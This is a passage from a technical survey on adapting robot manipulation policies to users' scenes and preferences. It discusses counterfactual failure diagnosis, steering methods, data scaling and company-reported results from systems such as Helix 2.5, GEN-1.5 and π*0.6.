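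People usually know which parts of a scene matter for their own task. In the example in *CIVIL* (2025), a paper on teaching robots from images, a camera films a cup, a bowl and other items on a kitchen counter. The human teacher knows that only the cup's position and orientation matter, but the robot does not. Peng and colleagues' method, DFA (short for Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation), collects this knowledge after a failure:

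1. The robot attempts the task in the user's scene, and the user judges whether it succeeded. The method needs this verdict because it has no access to $R'$.
2. After a failure, the user demonstrates the task once in the same scene.
3. A computer edits the initial scene and runs the unchanged policy from each edited version. It looks for the smallest edit after which the policy's actions match the user's.
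4. The user sees the failed run, the successful run from the edited scene and the property that differs between them, then answers whether that property should matter for the task.
5. If it should not, the computer copies the user's demonstration with every possible value of the property, keeps the actions and fine-tunes the policy on the result. If it should, the computer makes no such copies.

Formally, the search in step 3 solves

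$$\min_{\Delta\phi}\ \sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}\big[\Phi(s_0')_i^j \neq \Phi(s_0^{\text{cf}})_i^j\big] \quad \text{such that} \quad |a_t^{\text{cf}} - a_t^{h}| < \epsilon \ \text{ for all } t$$

Here $s_0'$ is the scene in which the robot failed and $s_0^{\text{cf}}$ is the scene after the edit $\Delta\phi$. The list of visual concepts $\Phi$ is indexed by object $i$ and property $j$, so the sum counts the properties that the edit changes. The user's actions are $a_t^h$, the policy's actions in the edited scene are $a_t^{\text{cf}}$, and $\epsilon$ is now a tolerance rather than an error rate.

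In the mug example, the robot crashes on its way to a glass mug. Suppose it still crashes when the computer either removes the coffee table or recolours the mug, but moves as the user did when the computer changes the glass to ceramic. Changing the material and removing the table together would also work, but the search returns only the material change because it takes fewer edits. Peng and colleagues call the successful run a *counterfactual demonstration* because it shows what the robot would have done in a slightly different scene.

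The search reveals that the mug's material affects the policy, which the user could hardly guess. The user's answer is still needed to determine whether the material should affect it, because that is a fact about $R'$ that no search of the network could find.

### What the participants could and could not see

Peng and colleagues first checked whether users need the counterfactual. In a pilot study, five people each tried to name, without help, the concepts that mattered in five VIMA tasks. None did better than chance. Two listed too many concepts because they did not know how each one would affect the robot. The other three listed too few. For the task "pick up the object and put it on the blue pan", they chose the goal's colour but not its shape, since they assumed the goal would always be a pan.

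The main study had 20 participants at MIT, 10% of whom had worked with machine learning. It used three simulated environments. The first was the small grid with a coloured goal. In the second, Minigrid, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 35 steps. In the third, VIMA, a robot arm had to put an object on a target. The test tasks changed a property of an object, added a distractor or moved something. Each participant completed 12 tasks, which gave 240 responses.

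Participants had to name what caused the failure, and an answer counted as correct only if it named both the right object and the right property. If the cause was a changed location, which is not in the list of concepts, the correct answer was "none". People who saw the counterfactual were significantly more accurate than people who saw only the failed run ($p < .001$ in all three environments). The gain was largest in VIMA, which has by far the most concepts to choose from.

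That $p$-value makes the result look more certain than it is. The test treats the responses as independent, although each person gave several. The paper calls the design between-subject, which would mean separate groups, but its description of the procedure reads as if the same people answered first without the counterfactual and then with it. If so, some of the improvement could come from having a second attempt.

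Peng and colleagues also tested whether people would reject a wrong augmentation. In some tasks the changed property mattered, for example when the goal was to go to the blue object and the counterfactual showed success with a red one. Participants correctly rejected the counterfactual in 79% of these cases, and their answers differed significantly from those on matching tasks where the property did not matter. In the other 21% they accepted it, and DFA would then copy the demonstration with every colour and train the robot to ignore the property that the goal depends on.

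The researchers assigned these goals, so the 79% measures how well people apply a goal someone has just given them, not how well they can answer questions about their own preferences, which they may never have put into words.

The last experiment compared four ways of choosing which concept to augment before fine-tuning: at random, from participants' answers without counterfactuals, from their answers with counterfactuals, and from perfect knowledge. More accurate choices made fine-tuning more efficient. The two conditions based on participants' answers were partly simulated. The computer augmented the correct concept as often as participants in that condition had identified it, and a random concept the rest of the time. The comparison included only tasks where the changed property was irrelevant, so it measured the benefit of a correct augmentation but not the harm from a wrong one.

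### What the search needs

DFA works only on properties in its list of concepts. Peng and colleagues chose the list for each environment and told participants what was on it. DFA also requires an image editor that can change one property of one object without changing anything else, and they assume such an editor is available. They name both requirements as limitations and note that real scenes can contain any number of objects.

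The search tried every option, using privileged information about the order of the objects. A VIMA scene with one object and one target allows 216 changes to a single shape or colour and about 16,000 changes to two of them. Testing each candidate requires a complete run of the policy from a scene that does not physically exist. This is easy in a simulator, but in a kitchen the system would need a simulated copy of the room or a model that generates every later image as the arm moves.

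The matching rule can also reject an edit that fixed the robot's behavior. For example, if the user's demonstration goes around a pot from the left and the policy goes around it from the right, their actions differ at every step. Peng and colleagues mention that measures comparing whole trajectories could replace the step-by-step distance.

In the study, the demonstrations came from an *oracle*, a program that always performs the task correctly. Participants never had to move a robot arm, so the experiment did not test the step of the method that is most laborious for real users. Participants could also answer only that one value of a property was acceptable or that all values were. They could not, for example, accept a blue or green mug but reject a red one.

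### Wrong goal or wrong motion

A robot that brings the wrong object may have pursued the wrong goal or pursued the right one badly. Peng, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adaptation via Human Diagnosis of Task Distribution Shift*, call these *what* and *how* failures. They trained agents with an attention mechanism that masks the image to show users what the agent treats as relevant to its task. Participants identified the type of failure significantly better when they saw the masked image than when they saw only the agent's actions. The researchers also report that fine-tuning with these diagnoses improved performance.

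Suppose a robot is meant to fetch a cup but reaches for the lamp behind it. If the mask highlights the lamp, the robot needs examples in which the cup and the lamp are apart. If the mask highlights the cup but the gripper closes before reaching it, the robot needs examples of grasping the cup.

As with the coin in CoinRun, a *what* failure does not prove a reward shift. Peng's thesis, *Leveraging Humans to Detect and Fix Representation Misalignment* (2023), which includes DFA, likewise separates errors in inferring the user's reward from errors in choosing actions. The robot makes both kinds of error, and a mask cannot show what the demonstrators intended.

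DFA has the same limit. An owner's answer that colour matters is evidence about $R'$ but not about $R$. Repairing that owner's robot requires only $R'$, but the manufacturer has a reason to find out about $R$. If the demonstrators also cared about colour, every customer has a defective robot. Otherwise, only customers who share this owner's preference need a change.

Some robots have a separate stage for working out what the person wants, and an engineer can test that stage by replacing it. *EDITH* (2026) describes a robot that infers requests from a person's gaze and first-person video. One network turns these signals into subtasks, and another carries them out. In the failure analysis, a human replaced the first network and supplied correct subtasks. For example, if the full system succeeded in 55% of trials and the version with the human in 80%, misreading the person would account for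 25 points of the shortfall and moving the robot for 20. On average, misreading the person accounted for more of the failures, although the balance varied between tasks and the analysis had only two human evaluators.

An end-to-end policy has no such stage to replace, so Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, examine its activations instead. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations into individual features. They link each feature to the robot's position, movement or surroundings, then change it to see how the robot's actions respond. In simulation and on a physical robot, changes in these features helped detect and explain failures. This method could replace part of DFA's search, because it looks for causes inside the policy rather than in edited scenes. The user would still have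 to say whether a feature that responds to glass is a fault.

### Adapting without asking anyone

Some methods adapt a policy during use with no human input. *VANE* (2026) trains a vision-language-action model to predict features of future images, then checks the predictions against the images the cameras record later. It uses the errors to update a small set of learned prompts and keeps the rest of the network fixed. The method needs no rewards, expert actions or success labels.

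Updates of this kind can help with a state shift, as can the single demonstration that adapted π0.5 to a new camera position. They cannot resolve a reward shift, because the two mug owners could have kitchens that produce identical images.

### Photographs instead of a list of concepts

An owner who says "bring my cup" may mean one particular cup among several similar ones. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2025) lets the owner supply about five photographs of it. A standard detector finds every cup in the robot's camera image, and another pretrained network matches each photograph to the cup it most resembles. The system selects the cup with the most matches.

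The system then tints the chosen cup in the camera image, for example red, and changes the instruction from "pick up my cup" to "pick up the red object", leaving the policy's weights unchanged. A tracker keeps the tint on the same cup while the arm moves, even when the gripper briefly hides it.

This method depends on the policy responding to colour, whereas augmentation trains a policy to ignore it. The method would probably fail with a model like GR00T-N1.6, which misread colour words. It needs both the tint and the new wording. With only one of them, the policy chose among the similar objects almost at random.

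Lee and colleagues tested the method in two simulated benchmarks and in 160 episodes across eight tasks on a real SO-101 arm. It succeeded more often overall, and chose the correct object more often, than generic policies and methods that teach the model a new word for the object. It doesn't need DFA's list of concepts, search over edited scenes, user demonstration or fine-tuning, but it handles only preferences about which object to use. Because the photographs identify a particular cup rather than a general rule, an owner who considers all glass objects cups would have to register each acceptable mug separately.

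### Steering a policy towards pictures of a result

Du and Song (2025), in *DynaGuide*, let the user describe a preference through images of wanted and unwanted outcomes. Their method works on a frozen diffusion policy. At each step of refining the motion, a separate network, the *dynamics model*, predicts how the scene would look much later if the robot carried out the current draft of the motion. The method compares the prediction with the user's images and adjusts the draft to increase

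$$d = \log \sum_i e^{-D_i^{+}/\sigma} - \log \sum_j e^{-D_j^{-}/\sigma}$$

where $D_i^+$ is the squared distance between the predicted scene and wanted image $i$, $D_j^-$ is the same for unwanted image $j$, and $\sigma$ sets the scale. Distances are between features from DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, and not between pixels.

Suppose the user gives one picture of the robot holding a red cup as wanted and one of it holding a blue cup as unwanted, with $\sigma = 10$. A draft that leads towards the red cup might have a prediction at distance 20 from the wanted picture and 60 from the unwanted one, which gives $d = (60 - 20)/10 = 4$. A draft that leads towards the blue cup, with the distances reversed, gives −4. If there are several wanted images, a draft scores well when its prediction is close to any one of them.

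In CALVIN, a simulated desk with a drawer, switches, buttons and coloured cubes, the method produced the chosen behaviour in an average of 70% of trials involving the desk's fixed parts. This was 8.7 times the unguided policy's rate, which works out to about 8%. When the wanted images showed the robot and other objects in irrelevant positions, the method did 5.4 times as well as a policy trained to take a goal image as input. On a real arm, it steered a publicly available policy towards particular objects with up to 80% success.

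DynaGuide does not need DFA's concept lists, edited scenes or fine-tuning, but it does need a dynamics model trained on varied robot data. In the main CALVIN tests, the images of the desired outcome were the last frames of demonstrations of the target behaviour, so somebody had already made the robot do what the user wanted. A home user would have to arrange the desired result by hand and photograph it.

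Guidance that is too strong can also push the draft away from motions the policy knows, making the movement jerky or incoherent. Du and Song reduce this by repeating each denoising step several times. Unfamiliar objects are a more serious problem. *VG-Steer* (2026) notes that steering methods with learned guidance work well in familiar conditions but perform poorly when the guidance model becomes unreliable, for instance with new objects. If neither the policy nor the dynamics model was trained on glass mugs, a correct picture of the wanted result may not be enough.

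A simpler form of steering lets the user begin the movement. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) describes a method for policies that generate each motion as a sequence, one symbol at a time. The method inserts symbols derived from the user's input into the sequence, and the policy completes the rest without retraining.

### Choosing among the robot's own attempts

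Users may also want a motion that the robot never makes. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, start from the robot's own attempts. The robot performs a batch of trials, and the user selects the ones closest to what they want, such as those that lift the object highest. The researchers fine-tune the policy to produce two kinds of output, one modelled on the selected trials and one on all successful trials so far. They then combine the two to exaggerate the difference between them:

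$$p_w(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\left(\frac{p^{+}(\tau)}{p(\tau)}\right)^{w}$$

Here $p(\tau)$ is the probability of motion $\tau$ among all trials, $p^+(\tau)$ is its probability among the selected trials, and $w$ is the guidance strength. Suppose 10% of the trials lift the object high, and the user selects the best 40%, including all the high lifts. High lifts then make up 25% of the selection. The new policy lifts high 25% of the time with $w = 1$, 50% with $w = 2$, and 75% with $w = 3$.

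The formula alone can't produce a motion that never occurs, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. To go beyond the original range, the network has to generalise slightly past the selected examples, so that the next batch contains somewhat higher lifts for the user to choose from.

The task was to put a red cube on a plate with a real WidowX arm. π0.5 never succeeded without further training, so Rho and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 100 demonstrations. Three rounds of 50 trials then raised the cube's maximum height from 10.7 to 19.8 cm. Three more rounds added only 0.6 cm. In a separate test, five rounds of 30 trials cut the time per task from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. Success stayed above 90% in most rounds.

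Steering reduced success more in simulation. On LIBERO tasks, π0.5 became 25% to 38% faster within 400 trials and lifted a bowl 65% higher within 320, but the most aggressive steering reduced success by 20% to 30%. The selections in these simulated tests were based on a measured quantity, such as the height of the bowl, and a real user might be less consistent. PrefPI produced a larger change than other methods of learning from preferences on two of three tasks that required new behaviour. On the third, a method called FDPP achieved a larger detour and a higher success rate, but used about twice as many trials.

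PrefPI doesn't need DFA's concept list or image editor, and users don't have to demonstrate their preference. But the robot has to run 150 trials, a person has to compare them, and the policy's weights change for each new preference. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026) describes fine-tuning for every new preference as impractical after deployment.

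The tests also involved preferences about things that vary by degree, such as height, speed and distance. The choice between two mugs has no intermediate options. If the policy always brings the glass one when the owner wants the other, all its attempts are equally wrong, and the owner has no better attempt to select.

### Preferences that the user can switch

A household may need a robot that changes its behaviour on request, because household members disagree or one person wants different things on different days. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) learns several reward dimensions, and the user chooses at test time which one the policy should optimise. Over four tasks on real robots, its average success rate was 75%, against 31% for behaviour cloning and 33% to 34% for versions that learned from a single overall preference. Success rates rose substantially on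 every task, including from 10% to 55% in folding shorts and from 33% to 81% in placing a cube into a bowl.

These success rates reflect both better execution and better following of the user's choice, but a separate test measures only the latter. When users specified a bowl, the policy put the cube into it most of the time, whereas the two comparison methods chose almost at random. Unlike DFA, which edits the scene after a failure, this method switches between preferences learned in training.

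*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) tries to carry such preferences over to new tasks. Demonstrations of some source tasks are labeled by how the robot performs them. A new task still needs demonstrations, but the method assigns their preference labels itself. Before it adapted to the new tasks, the policy followed the requested preference in 80% of trials on one and 88% on the other, but it succeeded at the tasks less often. Adapting it requires care because this can weaken its response to the preference command. Users can choose only preferences labeled in the source tasks, so someone who wants something else would still have to demonstrate it or compare the robot's attempts.

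## How far more and broader demonstrations help

Many failures in the controlled tests happened because the recordings did not include the camera position, object or layout being tested. Nobody can record every scene, so the benefit of recording more of them depends on how well a network handles new combinations of things it has seen separately.

### Counting scenes

Suppose kitchens differ in the type of mug, its position, the table surface, the lighting and the camera position. If each of these five factors has ten possible values, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 different scenes. Recording 50 demonstrations of 20 seconds in each scene would take about 27,800 hours, or more than three years without a break.

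An engineer can instead start from one base scene and change one factor at a time. That takes 1 + 5 × 9 = 46 scenes and about 13 hours of recording.

Ten scenes could show every value once, with the third mug always on the third table under the third lamp, and so on. But the factors would then always change together, as with the cup that always stood in front of the lamp, and the recordings wouldn't show which factor should determine the action. The 46 scenes avoid this problem because each differs from the base scene in only one factor.

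However, the 46 scenes never combine two unusual values. Any two factors have 100 possible pairs of values, and the scenes cover only 19 of them. Covering every pair would take at least 100 scenes.

### Whether policies combine what they saw separately

Recording variations separately sometimes leaves out a motion the robot needs when they are combined. Suppose the recordings show a mug against the wall with its handle facing the room, and a mug in the middle of the table with its handle turned away. If a mug stands against the wall with its handle towards the wall, the robot may have to turn it before grasping it, and no recording shows that motion. A new lamp and a new tablecloth don't cause this problem, because the correct motion stays the same under both.

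Even when the correct motion follows from the parts, the network may not produce it. In an early study of this question, *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023), Xie, Lee and colleagues used a real robot and a simulator with 19 tasks and 11 factors. They measured the *generalisation gap*, the drop in success between the training scenes and scenes with new values of some factor. For most pairs of factors, the effects did not compound. For example, a new table texture together with new distracting objects was no harder than the new texture alone.

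In Fei and colleagues' later tests on LIBERO-Plus, by contrast, pairs of changes hurt OpenVLA-OFT more than the separate effects predicted. The two studies used different networks, tasks and sizes of change, so neither result establishes how combined changes affect other policies.

Both studies tested values that were absent from training. The 46-scene plan relies on an easier skill, handling new combinations of values that the policy has already seen separately. Gao, Xie and colleagues tested this skill in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (2024). Their policies did combine factors, but on a real robot this depended on adding data from earlier robot datasets. In entirely new environments, a policy trained with a collection plan that relied on such combinations succeeded in 77.5% of trials, compared with 2.5% for policies trained on data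 without deliberate variation.

Combining a known object with a known motion seems harder than combining a known mug with a known tablecloth. In tests by Tsagkas and colleagues, π0.5 did well on trained pairs of skill and object but poorly on swapped ones. An engineer planning recordings should therefore vary lighting and backgrounds sparingly and use the saved time to record combinations that change the motion. A small overlap between recordings can also help a lot, as with the third object that Xing and colleagues filmed from both cameras.

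### More rooms or more repetitions

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how success grows with data in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots, varying the number of environments, objects and demonstrations. Performance in new environments followed roughly a power law in the number of training environments and objects. Once each environment had enough demonstrations, adding more in the same environments made little difference.

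After 49 recordings on the same table, a fiftieth mostly repeats them, while the first recording in another kitchen adds a new table, new light and a new background. Guided by this idea, Lin and colleagues had four people collect data for one afternoon. The resulting policies succeeded about 90% of the time on two tasks in new environments with new objects. Each policy could do only one task, and the new objects belonged to a familiar category.

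A power law also shows how expensive the last failures are. If the shortfall from perfect performance is $g$ with $n$ environments, the law has the form

$$g(n) = c\, n^{-\beta}$$

where $c$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the measurements. Take $\beta = 0.5$ as an illustration, with a shortfall of 40% after 8 environments. Every fourfold increase in environments then halves the shortfall, so it is 20% after 32 environments and 10% after 128. Reducing it to 1% would take 12,800 environments. With $\beta = 1$ it would take only 320, so a small error in the fitted exponent makes an enormous difference to the forecast.

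Physical Intelligence tested how much different kinds of data contributed to π0.5, its April 2025 model, by training versions that each left out one kind and comparing them in familiar and unfamiliar settings. The *follow rate* measures how well the robot follows instructions.

| Training data | Success, familiar settings | Follow rate, familiar settings | Follow rate, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|---|
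| Everything | 83% | 86% | 94% |
| Without web images and text | 82% | 86% | 80% |
| Without data from other types of robot | 67% | 74% | 67% |
| Without stationary robots in many other homes | 57% | 66% | 33% |

Removing the web data barely changed performance in familiar settings but lowered it by 14 points in unfamiliar ones, so a company that tested only in its own laboratory would have concluded that the data was useless. Removing the recordings from other homes lowered the follow rate by 20 points in familiar settings and 61 points in unfamiliar ones. The 94% in unfamiliar settings is higher than the 86% in familiar ones, probably because the two sets of tests differed in difficulty, so the useful comparisons are within each column.

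These are the company's own figures, and they do not completely separate variety from quantity, because leaving out a source of data also shrinks the dataset. The pattern still agrees with Lin and colleagues' result. It is also hard to explain by quantity alone, because a shortage of data should have hurt performance to a similar degree in both kinds of setting.

### Thirty homes that the robot had never entered

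The largest recent test of this kind comes from Figure, a US maker of humanoid robots, which reported results for its model Helix 2.5 in September 2026. In 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, the robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed. It completed the whole task in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). An otherwise identical network without pretraining on human behaviour succeeded in about 9%.

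According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, with at most a minute for each. A folded towel counted only if its four corners came within about an inch of one another. Figure fixed these criteria before the tests, gave no partial credit, and counted a trial as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. For each task, Figure used the same network weights in all 30 homes and did not use any results from the homes to choose them.

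"Unseen" meant that Figure had recorded no data in the homes and that none of the toys, towels or bedding had appeared in the recordings that taught the robot the three tasks. An AI model checked this, and people reviewed its work. The robot had to use the beds and sofas already in the homes.

The tasks were not new, since Figure had trained the robot on tidying, folding and bed-making in other places. Its pretraining data, a collection of human behaviour called Index, also included similar activities, although 爱范儿 reports that no tested task made up more than 1.90% of it. Because Index is so large, a small share can still be a lot of practice. Леви, in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*, reports that people record everyday activities for Index with a phone app and wearable cameras, adding about 35 minutes of video every second. That is 50,400 hours a day, 1.9% of which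 is about 960 hours.

The comparison network started from random weights, so the jump from 9% to 56% shows how much pretraining helps compared with none, but not whether videos of human behaviour work better than the web images and text other developers start from. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a network pretrained on images and language. A model of that kind trained on the same task data would have been a more informative comparison.

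Reports differ slightly on the lower number, but the gap is very large either way. Леви gives 8.3% instead of 9%, while 爱范儿 reports a relative improvement of 522%, which implies about 9.1%.

The 56% success rate is less certain than 420 trials would normally make it, because the trials took place in only 30 homes. If the trials were independent, the standard error would be 2.4 percentage points. If the robot's success rate instead varied between homes with a standard deviation of 20 points, because some homes had narrow bedrooms or low beds, the standard error with 14 trials per home would be about 4.3 points. That is still small compared with a gap of 47 points.

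爱范儿 also reports that Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much adaptation data, and that Helix 02 achieved that rate only at a single site where Figure had collected data. This is good evidence that broad pretraining can replace recordings in the user's own home, at least for these chores. In the earlier *Project Go-Big*, Figure trained a robot to walk through cluttered homes using only video filmed from people's own viewpoint, but that result did not involve handling objects.

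These are all company figures. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the Helix 2.5 results have not yet had independent peer review.

### Ten tasks learned from a few seconds of data

Generalist, another US robotics company, published *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* in August 2026. The paper describes a pretrained model that takes 30 seconds of video and other sensor data as input. To test how quickly the model can pick up a new task, a person places one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds in this input, and the robot then attempts the task without any change to the model's weights. On ten tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded 59% of the time on average.

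Success rose to 83% after ten steps of gradient descent on five minutes of recordings per task, or about 50 demonstrations. Earlier robot models could need tens of thousands of steps to learn a new task. The ten steps changed the weights by less than 0.15%, which Generalist interprets as the training slightly rearranging what the network already knows. Li and colleagues' result with the moved camera supports this interpretation, because a tiny correction recovered most of π0.5's lost success.

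"New" means less here than in Figure's test, because some of the pretraining data may have closely resembled the ten tasks. Generalist did not design that data around the tasks, but it also chose the tasks without regard to what the data contained. Pretraining had run for more than eight months on activities in homes, warehouses and factories. Generalist did look for similar recordings in one case, where the robot had trained on a few minutes of sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When given a dustpan, the robot scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. A search of about 1.9 million scenes in the pretraining data found nothing close to this.

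The tasks were simple and short, and the company describes the success rates as modest. It also says that skills learned from a single demonstration in the context window are more brittle than skills learned through further training.

### Familiar motions in new surroundings

Google DeepMind's results suggest that broad data overcomes changes in how a scene looks before other kinds of novelty. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives the company's 2025 model progress scores, which measure how far the robot got with a task and are therefore more generous than success rates. The model scored 0.83 under conditions like those of its training, 0.81 when the scene looked different, 0.76 with new instructions, 0.70 on new tasks and 0.54 when the robot had to move in new ways.

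The loss from a changed appearance was 0.02, while the loss from new motions was 0.29. This agrees with the controlled tests, where moving objects and changing starting poses did more damage than changing colours and backgrounds. It is also a reason for caution about Helix 2.5, because the beds and rooms were new but the robot had already trained on making beds.

The July 2026 figures for Gemini Robotics 2 are harder to use for this purpose because Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* lists them by task and type of hand, without separating familiar scenes from unfamiliar ones. With the same hands, a humanoid successfully picked up objects from a shelf 76.3% of the time, from a table 68.4% of the time and from the floor 45.7% of the time. With a different pair of hands, it unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. In a home, these differences would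 be much more noticeable than the effect of a change in the scene, such as a new tablecloth.

The laboratory and factory results reported for Gemini Robotics 2.5 do not isolate unfamiliar scenes either. Parada, who leads robotics at DeepMind, says developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in specific situations and the ability to do many different tasks, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*.

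### Corrections and the robot's own trials

More demonstrations of the usual kind mostly show the task going well. Suppose a robot already succeeds in 96% of its attempts. If an operator records 1,000 more demonstrations, most of them repeat what the robot can already do. If the operator instead watches the robot make 1,000 attempts and takes over whenever it is about to fail, the result is about 40 recordings of situations the robot handles badly, each showing how a person recovers from a state that the robot's own errors produced.

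Large systems now use *correction data*, in which an operator steers the robot out of trouble. The method is much like DAgger, except that in DAgger the operator only labels the robot's states.

The robot's own attempts add something that corrections lack, because they show which of its actions lead to success. Physical Intelligence used both in its π*0.6 model of November 2025. The method works as follows:

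1. The robot attempts the task many times. People take over when necessary and mark whether each attempt succeeded.
2. A second network learns to predict from the images how many steps remain until the task is done, with a large penalty for failure.
3. A computer compares these predictions before and after each stretch of motion and labels the stretch as good or bad.
4. Engineers train the policy on all the recordings, with the label as an extra input. They always label the human corrections as good.
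5. In use, the robot receives the label "good" every time.

For example, suppose the second network predicts 200 remaining steps, and the robot then moves for 50 steps. If the new prediction is 120, the robot is 30 steps ahead of the forecast, so the motion was good. If it is 180, the robot is 30 steps behind, so the motion was bad. The policy still learns by copying recorded actions, but it also learns which ones to copy when it has to do well.

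The company reports that the method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry. Plain imitation could not easily have produced the gain in speed, since a policy that copies its operators tends to work at their speed. Rho and colleagues' robot likewise became much faster by learning from selected attempts of its own.

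This kind of practice requires someone to reset the scene and judge the outcome, and a robot that practises with one espresso machine becomes more reliable mainly with that machine. The person who marks an attempt as a success also supplies a reward, which behaviour cloning lacks. If the company's staff do the marking, the reward reflects their judgement rather than the owner's.

### From most attempts to nearly all

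Average success and reliability improve at very different rates. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, assesses a robot's reliability separately from its ability to transfer to new environments and objects. Reliability matters in long tasks. If a robot has to put 14 toys into a basket and its success with each is independent of the others, its chance of putting them all away is its success rate on one toy raised to the power of 14.

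| Success with the whole room | Success with each toy | Failures per 1,000 toys |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 84.2% | 158 |
| 56% | 95.9% | 41 |
| 90% | 99.25% | 7.5 |
| 99% | 99.93% | 0.7 |

The first two rows use Figure's averages over all three chores as an illustration, not its results for tidying alone. On this model, pretraining on human behaviour cut the errors per toy by a factor of about four. Going from there to a robot that fails in one room out of a hundred would take a further reduction by a factor of 57. The next chart from a robot company may therefore show a steep rise in average success even though the robot is still far from dependable. (If the robot can pick up a dropped toy and try again, it needs less accuracy per grasp, which is one reason to teach it to recover.)

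Rare events add to the difficulty. An event that occurs in one episode out of 1,000, such as a towel caught under a chair leg, has a 20% chance of being absent from 1,600 random demonstrations. If there are 50 such events, about ten will be missing, and the robot will meet one of them in roughly 1% of its episodes. That is a small loss for a robot that succeeds 56% of the time, but it equals all the failures allowed for a robot that should succeed 99% of the time.

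Developers can reach high reliability by narrowing the task. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) reports that GEN-1, the predecessor of GEN-1.5, reached 99% after training on individual tasks. GEN-1.5 reached 83% with five minutes of data per task. DeepMind reached 96% in work on car parts at Mercedes-Benz plants, and Kanishka Rao, one of its directors, said the remaining 4% would be difficult to close.

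Home robots still depend on people. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that 1X plans to deliver its NEO home robot with basic autonomy and let owners book a remote expert for unfamiliar or complicated jobs. Figure cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

### Whose idea of a tidy room

Figure's test used the same definition of a tidy living room in every tidying trial, with all the toys in the basket. A child who has spent an hour building a railway on the carpet would define it differently. The test varied the homes and objects but kept the reward fixed, so the 56% measures how well the robot copes with state shift, not how often the people who live in those homes would have wanted the result.

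More recordings from other households would not solve this problem. In the example where 70% of owners want the glass mug and 30% do not, a million recordings would give a very accurate estimate of the 70%, but the robot would still have no way to determine which kind of owner had just spoken.

Broad data can help a little if the scene contains clues about what the owner wants. Suppose half of the homes have a shelf of glass mugs, and 95% of owners in those homes want the glass mug, compared with 45% in the other homes. The overall share is still 70%. A robot that has learned this pattern can bring the glass mug in homes with the shelf and a ceramic one elsewhere, which satisfies (95 + 55)/2 = 75% of owners instead of 70%. More data cannot raise this number unless it reveals another clue. The remaining quarter of owners would have to say what they want.

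Pretraining also gives the robot habits that the user didn't ask for. Generalist reports that versions of GEN-1.5 trained only to put one block into one bowl sometimes sorted several blocks by colour or category. The company presents this as a form of physical common sense, and many users would welcome it, but not a user who had arranged the blocks for a game. Generalist also found that this improvisation was stronger when the model was trained for fewer steps on the user's task, presumably because it stayed closer to what it had learned from other people.

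Unlike a million demonstrations by strangers, a demonstration by the robot's owner is evidence about that owner's goal. If the model can take a demonstration as input, the owner can show the robot what to do in a few seconds and show it something different the next day. The demonstration is still ambiguous, because if the owner drops a red marker into a cup, the robot has to guess whether the blue one belongs there too.
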